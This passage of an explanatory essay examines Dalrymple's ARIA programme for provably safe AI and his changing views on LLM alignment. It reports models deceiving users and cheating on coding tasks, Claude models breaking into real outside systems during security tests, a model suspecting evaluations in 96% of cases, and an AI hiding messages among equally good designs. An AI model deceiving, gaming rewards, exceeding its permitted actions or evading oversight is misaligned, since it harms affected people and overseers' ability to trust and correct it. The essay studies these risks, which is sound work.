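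His more recent proposal gives the AI less freedom to exploit a hole. People would ask the AI to solve only problems with a single correct answer. For a mask, they would specify the cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape and the most uniform curvature. The AI would have to prove that exactly one design was best, so it could not hide a message by choosing among equally good designs. If the model is wrong, though, the one permitted answer may still be dangerous.

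The restriction would also limit AI's economic value. Dalrymple spent about ten minutes of his January 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute on the performance penalty of verified AI. He later estimated on The Cognitive Revolution that tasks people could specify this tightly generate 5% to 12% of GDP. That is a lot of useful work, but companies would have a strong incentive to use less restricted AI for the rest.

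### AI gets better at proofs

Dalrymple's bet that AI could find the proofs looks much better in 2026 than it did in 2022. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that language models suit this work even though they make things up, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. Human checking is much slower. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that mathematicians needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of the theorem.

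Anthropic made a similar case for ordinary software in a report on large language models (LLMs) titled *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. This progress supports Dalrymple's claim that AI can take over the search for proofs. It helps little with the world model, because a program is already a formal object. The definitions of the programming language and the chip specify what every instruction does, so most of the modelling is finished before the proof begins. A requirement such as "no memory errors" is also unusually clear. For a hospital or an epidemic, people would have to work out the rules from incomplete data and then agree on what counts as harm. The LessWrong sceptic had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but doubted that it would help with models and specifications.

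Ordinary software also differs from the trained neural-network controllers that the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis was about. Dalrymple now describes a large, untrusted AI developing small neural networks, each doing a single job that people can check. When Labenz said it was hard to prove much about even a small network, Dalrymple talked about choosing narrower things to verify and gave no example of a verified network.

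### Models of games, grids and people

There is less evidence about modelling. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction, but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". In 2022 Dalrymple agreed with a reader that the work should begin with worlds far simpler than ours, and AI agents are now making progress on such worlds. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes language-model agents that produced models of 25 public games, with tests and proofs in Lean. Unlike a national power grid or a pandemic, a game has exact rules, written in its code, and an agent can try a move repeatedly to find out what it does.

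Programmers are also turning the mathematics of Knightian uncertainty into usable software. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) presents a small programming language that combines this uncertainty with ordinary chance. As in Liell-Cock and Staton's theory, each unknown has a name, which solves the problem of the coin and the switch in code as well as on paper. The language handles both kinds of uncertainty with the same machinery until the final calculation, so programmers don't need to build separate systems.

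Dalrymple expects the method to work on larger systems because the best scientific theories are simple. An engineering design such as a computer chip may have billions of parts, but the laws that govern it are short enough for people to learn. He told The Cognitive Revolution that civilisation already has roughly the right scientific models at the scale of its infrastructure, although many are not yet in a form computers can use. Thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI, would check the formal versions.

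This is plausible for power lines and pipelines. But one of Dalrymple's own reasons for wanting a common language was that a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. That change depends on how millions of people behave, which no short law predicts. A modeller can allow for a very wide range of behaviour, but then the bounds may again become too loose to justify approving anything useful.

The published TA1.1 work doesn't settle whether the real world can be modelled and the proofs found. Dalrymple said in July 2026 that the programme had funded mostly theory and had no world-modelling tool that people could try, though implementation was beginning. The industrial models in the programme's notebook are progress on joining different kinds of description. To test whether one of them is true, researchers could compare it with a year of records from a real plant and count how often the plant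 did something the model had ruled out.

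## How faster AI progress and trust in language models changed his case

Dalrymple always thought there was a better way to make AI safe than proofs. In a Q&A under his December 2022 plan, he wrote that he would prefer people to be able to trust AIs as "something more like virtuous moral agents". He chose proofs because he feared that nobody would learn to build such agents before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most of what people can. He thought a defensive AI restrained by proofs would need much less insight into ethics and could hold off the danger while others worked on building virtuous agents.

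He called this a compromise and attributed it to short timelines and slow theoretical progress. It was also temporary, since he imagined limiting the top-level AI in his plan to some number of decades. The case for the theory therefore depended on the forecasts that trustworthy AI would come too late and that the proofs would come in time.

By 2026 he had given up both. His estimate of five to ten years meant the method would be ready between 2027 and 2032. He told The Cognitive Revolution that this now looked too late to stop anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence, because the method would already have to be ready.

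The outline of his September 2024 interview on The Gradient lists AGI timelines as a topic but gives no forecast. The next topic is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. His views on how far that holds in practice changed a great deal soon afterwards.

### Dropping the machine-learning strand

The first change was faster progress in AI capabilities. In November 2025 Dalrymple told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected for its date. He said that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations, and that he was reacting to a trend across four or five models.

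The programme was about to choose a team for the second phase of TA2, the strand that would train AI systems to write models and find proofs. Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to gain many of those abilities soon anyway, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough to fund. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to TA1.

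Dalrymple wanted the tools to cover software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents and even informal knowledge, instead of focusing mainly on controllers for physical systems such as power grids. His leading test case was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between two points on the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for such connections, and AI was enabling more people to carry out sophisticated attacks on them.

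He gave two reasons for turning to software. Society had less time to prepare, and engineers find out much faster whether an idea works in software than in a power station. AI systems were also starting to carry out long research projects by themselves, which people would need better tools to oversee. He hoped that AI companies would train their models on the toolkit, since a proof is harder to fake than a passed test. (A model could still take advantage of a badly written specification.)

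Dropping the grant looks like a good decision, because general-purpose models have since become much better at writing proofs. The firewall is a less obvious choice for showing what TA1.1 can do. Software is already formal, and Dalrymple pointed out that DARPA, the American defence research agency, had shown a decade earlier that verification could make it meaningfully secure. Engineers could build an excellent firewall without a new way to combine a model of an epidemic with a model of a power grid, so a successful firewall would be weak evidence for the most ambitious part of the theory.

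### A world that won't agree on gatekeepers

The original programme also had a political goal, which was to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. In the thesis ARIA published in May 2026, Nora Ammann, by then the director, wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely and that the programme would instead concentrate on making society more resilient.

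Dalrymple had reached the same conclusion. In 2023 he supported international governance and spoke for it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By January 2026 he saw little hope in it, because governments had lost interest and anyone could download increasingly capable models. He explained this in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a LessWrong dialogue with a board member of the French Centre for AI Safety who uses the pseudonym Vals.

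On The Cognitive Revolution he put more weight on China's effort to make advanced chips without machines from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for them. He argued that, whether or not the effort works, China's leaders have enough reason to believe in it that a deal to slow down no longer makes strategic sense for them. He still considered his method technically feasible, but no longer believed that everyone with enough computing power could be made to use it. Narrower agreements still seemed possible to him, such as one to keep the most capable models from being freely downloadable.

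Losing that premise changed the mathematics surprisingly little. TA1.1 still aims at one framework in which people can build, combine and refine many modelling languages, with both ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty. The 2026 thesis is more exact about how general the framework should be. The set of possible states only has to be σ-compact, which roughly means that a sequence of well-behaved pieces can cover it, as the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover the whole number line. The set can be infinite, and its states need not be describable by a finite list of numbers.

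A specification may now compare the risk of harm with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, so a grid controller doesn't fail the specification because of a storm that would have cut the power anyway. The planned reference document should also come with a library of results about when models can be safely combined. The biggest difference is that Ammann expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of all this.

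### A concept of Good that models might discover

Dalrymple thinks that AI has become trustworthy, up to a point, though neither of the reasons in the 2026 thesis depends on this. In his January 2026 dialogue with Alfour, he said that between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models had grasped "the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good". A natural abstraction, a phrase Dalrymple learned from the researcher John Wentworth, is a concept that very different minds would arrive at because it captures something real. For example, mathematicians on another planet would presumably discover the integral.

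This was partly a return to an old belief. About 14 years earlier he had written on LessWrong that he wasn't worried about AI risk, because minds would naturally be drawn towards something worth valuing. He changed his mind after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaZero, a later system that learned board games entirely by playing itself, showed that a machine could become a superb strategist without learning anything about right and wrong. He still accepts that this is possible, but he now thinks the most efficient way to get broad strategic ability is to learn nearly all human concepts, including goodness, and make them more coherent.

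Dalrymple thinks today's models are in the right "basin", meaning that if they reflect on their values and improve themselves, they are more likely than not to become better. He doesn't claim that they are already good. He distinguishes between learning the concept of good, acting on it by default, and acting on it even when someone is trying to prevent that. Similarly, a student who understands calculus can still fail an exam question, but makes different mistakes from one who doesn't and improves more with practice.

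This is why he came to favour letting AI help to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). Since 2024, he argues, models have been writing training data for better models, which write better data in turn. He sees this as a kind of reflection that makes natural abstractions, including goodness, clearer. As evidence, he says that Opus 4.5 seemed to him closer to good than OpenAI's o3. Training for o3 relied heavily on automatically checked answers, whereas he thinks feedback from AI mattered more for Opus. The comparison is weak evidence, because models from two companies differ in many other ways.

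Vals raised the deeper problem that people learn how to behave by living among others and finding out what works, whereas a model that grades itself gets little such feedback. Dalrymple replied that the training texts already contain enough information, if someone directs the model's attention to the right patterns. But if the starting concept is slightly wrong, reflection might make it more coherent without making it more correct.

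The second part of his argument against a pause doesn't depend on any of this. He said that freely available methods for training reasoning models were already close to producing dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, so stopping now would leave the world without better AI to defend against them. He thought a pause in 2023 would have been wiser, but told Alfour that "it's too late now, the only way out is through". Vals expected many people to dispute how close the danger from open models was, since training runs were still so expensive.

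### What the 5–8% covers

In the dialogue with Vals, Dalrymple said that AI development would probably lead to systems able to end the current period of acute danger in a broadly acceptable way. He then called "the 5-8% risk" unacceptable without saying what it was a risk of, though the natural reading is the chance of a catastrophe instead. Vals also reported Dalrymple's view that language models scaled up to superintelligence were unlikely to kill everyone.

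In July he estimated the probability of doom at under 5%, down from between 70% and 80% in 2022. The Cognitive Revolution lists the five dangers he counted: that he is wrong about AI's attraction to wisdom, that solar farms take up land needed for food, that someone misuses biology, that a country launches a first strike with an untested weapon, and that two powerful and violent coalitions go to war.

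The list leaves out the gradual loss of human power to AI, which many people would call a catastrophe. Dalrymple considers it certain that biological humans will lose power this way, but doesn't think this has to be bad. He told Vals that keeping the distant future under recognisably human control was an "anti-goal". His 5% therefore can't be compared directly with the estimate of someone who counts a permanent loss of human control as doom. He and his critics disagree partly about what AI will do and partly about what would be a good result.

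Dalrymple bases this on an unusual theory of ethics. He imagines minds in different possible worlds that can't communicate but can simulate one another. Each has a reason to favour ways of life that it expects the others to favour too, and he identifies the good with what the largest coalition formed this way would choose. Since minds in one world can't use force against those in another, the coalition has to benefit all its members, and he thinks it would value bringing diverse information together. He connected this with the mathematics of TA1.1. He believes that value and meaning come from the overlap between systems, and said this is part of why he so strongly advocates building models from parts that share variables.

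A reader called the theory a "promissory note" and asked whether the largest coalition is well defined and whether what it wants is compatible with people flourishing in the near future. These are serious gaps, but the mathematics of shared variables works just as well without the idea of the coalition.

### Objections to his evidence

Alfour denied that either people or language models had found a natural abstraction of Good. He argued that human morality works fairly well close to everyday experience and breaks down outside it, and that if ethics resembled integration, we would have an agreed definition and whole classes of solved problems. Dalrymple answered that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral, and that physicists' failure to unite quantum mechanics with gravity doesn't mean there are no laws to find. His reply shows that disagreement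 is compatible with a moral truth, but it gives no reason to think that language models have found one.

Alfour's second objection was that the models lie. He found Claude Opus very deceptive in conversation and in writing code, and expected a society of a million copies to deceive him just as consistently. Dalrymple agreed that models often try to deceive their users. He blamed training on coding tasks, which had rewarded cheating, and hostile instructions from the companies that build products on the models. His explanation may be right, but it makes his claim hard to test, because he can take good behaviour as evidence that a model has grasped the concept and attribute bad behaviour to its training.

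The most personal objection was to how Dalrymple had come to hold these views. He acknowledged that his confidence had returned over the previous year "as a result of talking to LLMs about it". He thought question-and-answer tests captured none of what he had noticed, but that someone with more than 1,000 hours of experience could get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. Alfour replied that people's brains adapt to whatever they spend time with, however intelligent they are. He said that someone who talks to language models for long enough will start to share the models' associations and tastes, and to care what the models would think.

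In late 2024, Dalrymple had repeatedly used X to discourage people from having such conversations at all, and he conceded to Alfour that he would have stayed away if his own epistemic integrity were the priority. He went ahead because he thought he was unusually well suited to understanding the models and that humanity needed someone to do it. He still advises that some people, especially those who are very moral and mentally healthy, remain uninfluenced by language models. He thinks they would be a safeguard in case everyone else has been misled, and could give more legitimate approval to whatever idea of goodness the AIs arrive at.

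Another LessWrong writer, who had thought Dalrymple understood the danger better than almost anyone, saw a dilemma. Either he is right and the technical problem of aligning AI is basically solved, or he is wrong and language models have convinced an expert that they would stay safe as they became more powerful, which is alarming in itself. Others raised the more ordinary possibility that talking to models provides some evidence and Dalrymple is overconfident about it, as people often are. One compared today's models to a hindbrain that evolution had carefully aligned just before adding a prefrontal cortex.

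The dilemma is too stark, since Dalrymple claims only that the models have a good starting point. But nobody else can check his main evidence. Fable 5's introduction to the Cognitive Revolution episode includes the caveat that the model would be just as likely to agree with Dalrymple if it were merely reflecting what people find wise. A thousand more hours of conversation wouldn't show which explanation is right. Dalrymple has at least made some predictions, including that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032.

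### Break-ins and models that suspect a test

Models' behaviour outside conversation is better evidence, and some of it has been bad. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

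Four incidents can't refute Dalrymple, since he already accepts that models don't reliably act well, but the models' behaviour in them fell short of a standard he had set weeks before Anthropic began to disclose them. According to the introduction to the July podcast, he said that a good AI should treat simulations as real, because it can never be confident that it isn't in one. He criticised Anthropic for telling models during training that breaking the rules of a test is fine, which he thought taught them to regard tests as games. His explanation fits the incidents, but so does the simpler one that the models prioritised finishing the task over avoiding harm to others.

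The UK AI Security Institute reported a different difficulty in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good behaviour in such tests is therefore weaker evidence of good values, because a model with bad values would also have a reason to behave well. The finding doesn't show that the model would behave worse in ordinary use. Dalrymple's long conversations with models have the same problem as the tests, since a model can easily tell when someone is trying to find out whether it is wise.

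### Proofs for AIs that mean well

Even at his most optimistic, Dalrymple told Alfour that people should "definitely not" use language models in critical systems unless the models are required to use formal verification tools. In his dialogue with Vals, he suggested trusting AIs' intentions without trusting them to avoid mistakes. Proofs would catch the mistakes, along with any remaining deception. The most urgent job he described was for AIs to rewrite all critical software, with proofs that it is secure, before attackers could use AI to exploit its flaws.

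In July he added another use. Since he expects both rogue and well-meaning AIs, he wants the well-meaning ones to form a coalition strong enough to defend everyone. He thinks they can do so only if they can prove things to one another. One AI could then use software written by another without having to trust that it is safe. The proof would show that the software meets its specification, but not the motives of the AI that wrote it, so the coalition would need some other way to choose its members.

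For TA1.1, this makes the theory less decisive but useful in more scenarios. In 2022 it was supposed to help contain an AI that nobody could trust. Now a hospital or a grid operator could benefit from it without waiting for a treaty, whether AI turns out to be malicious or merely careless. But if nobody has to use a gatekeeper, it can't stop a reckless company from deploying AI without one.

If models can be trusted, they could also help with the parts of the plan that proofs can't verify, by writing much of the world model and suggesting what the specification should forbid. That would save experts a great deal of work. If the trust is misplaced, a model could also do the most damage here, because the checker accepts whatever assumptions it is given. Ammann's thesis therefore proposes that people concentrate their auditing on specifications and assumptions. For that to work, TA1.1's languages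 will have to remain readable to human experts, even if AIs do most of the writing.
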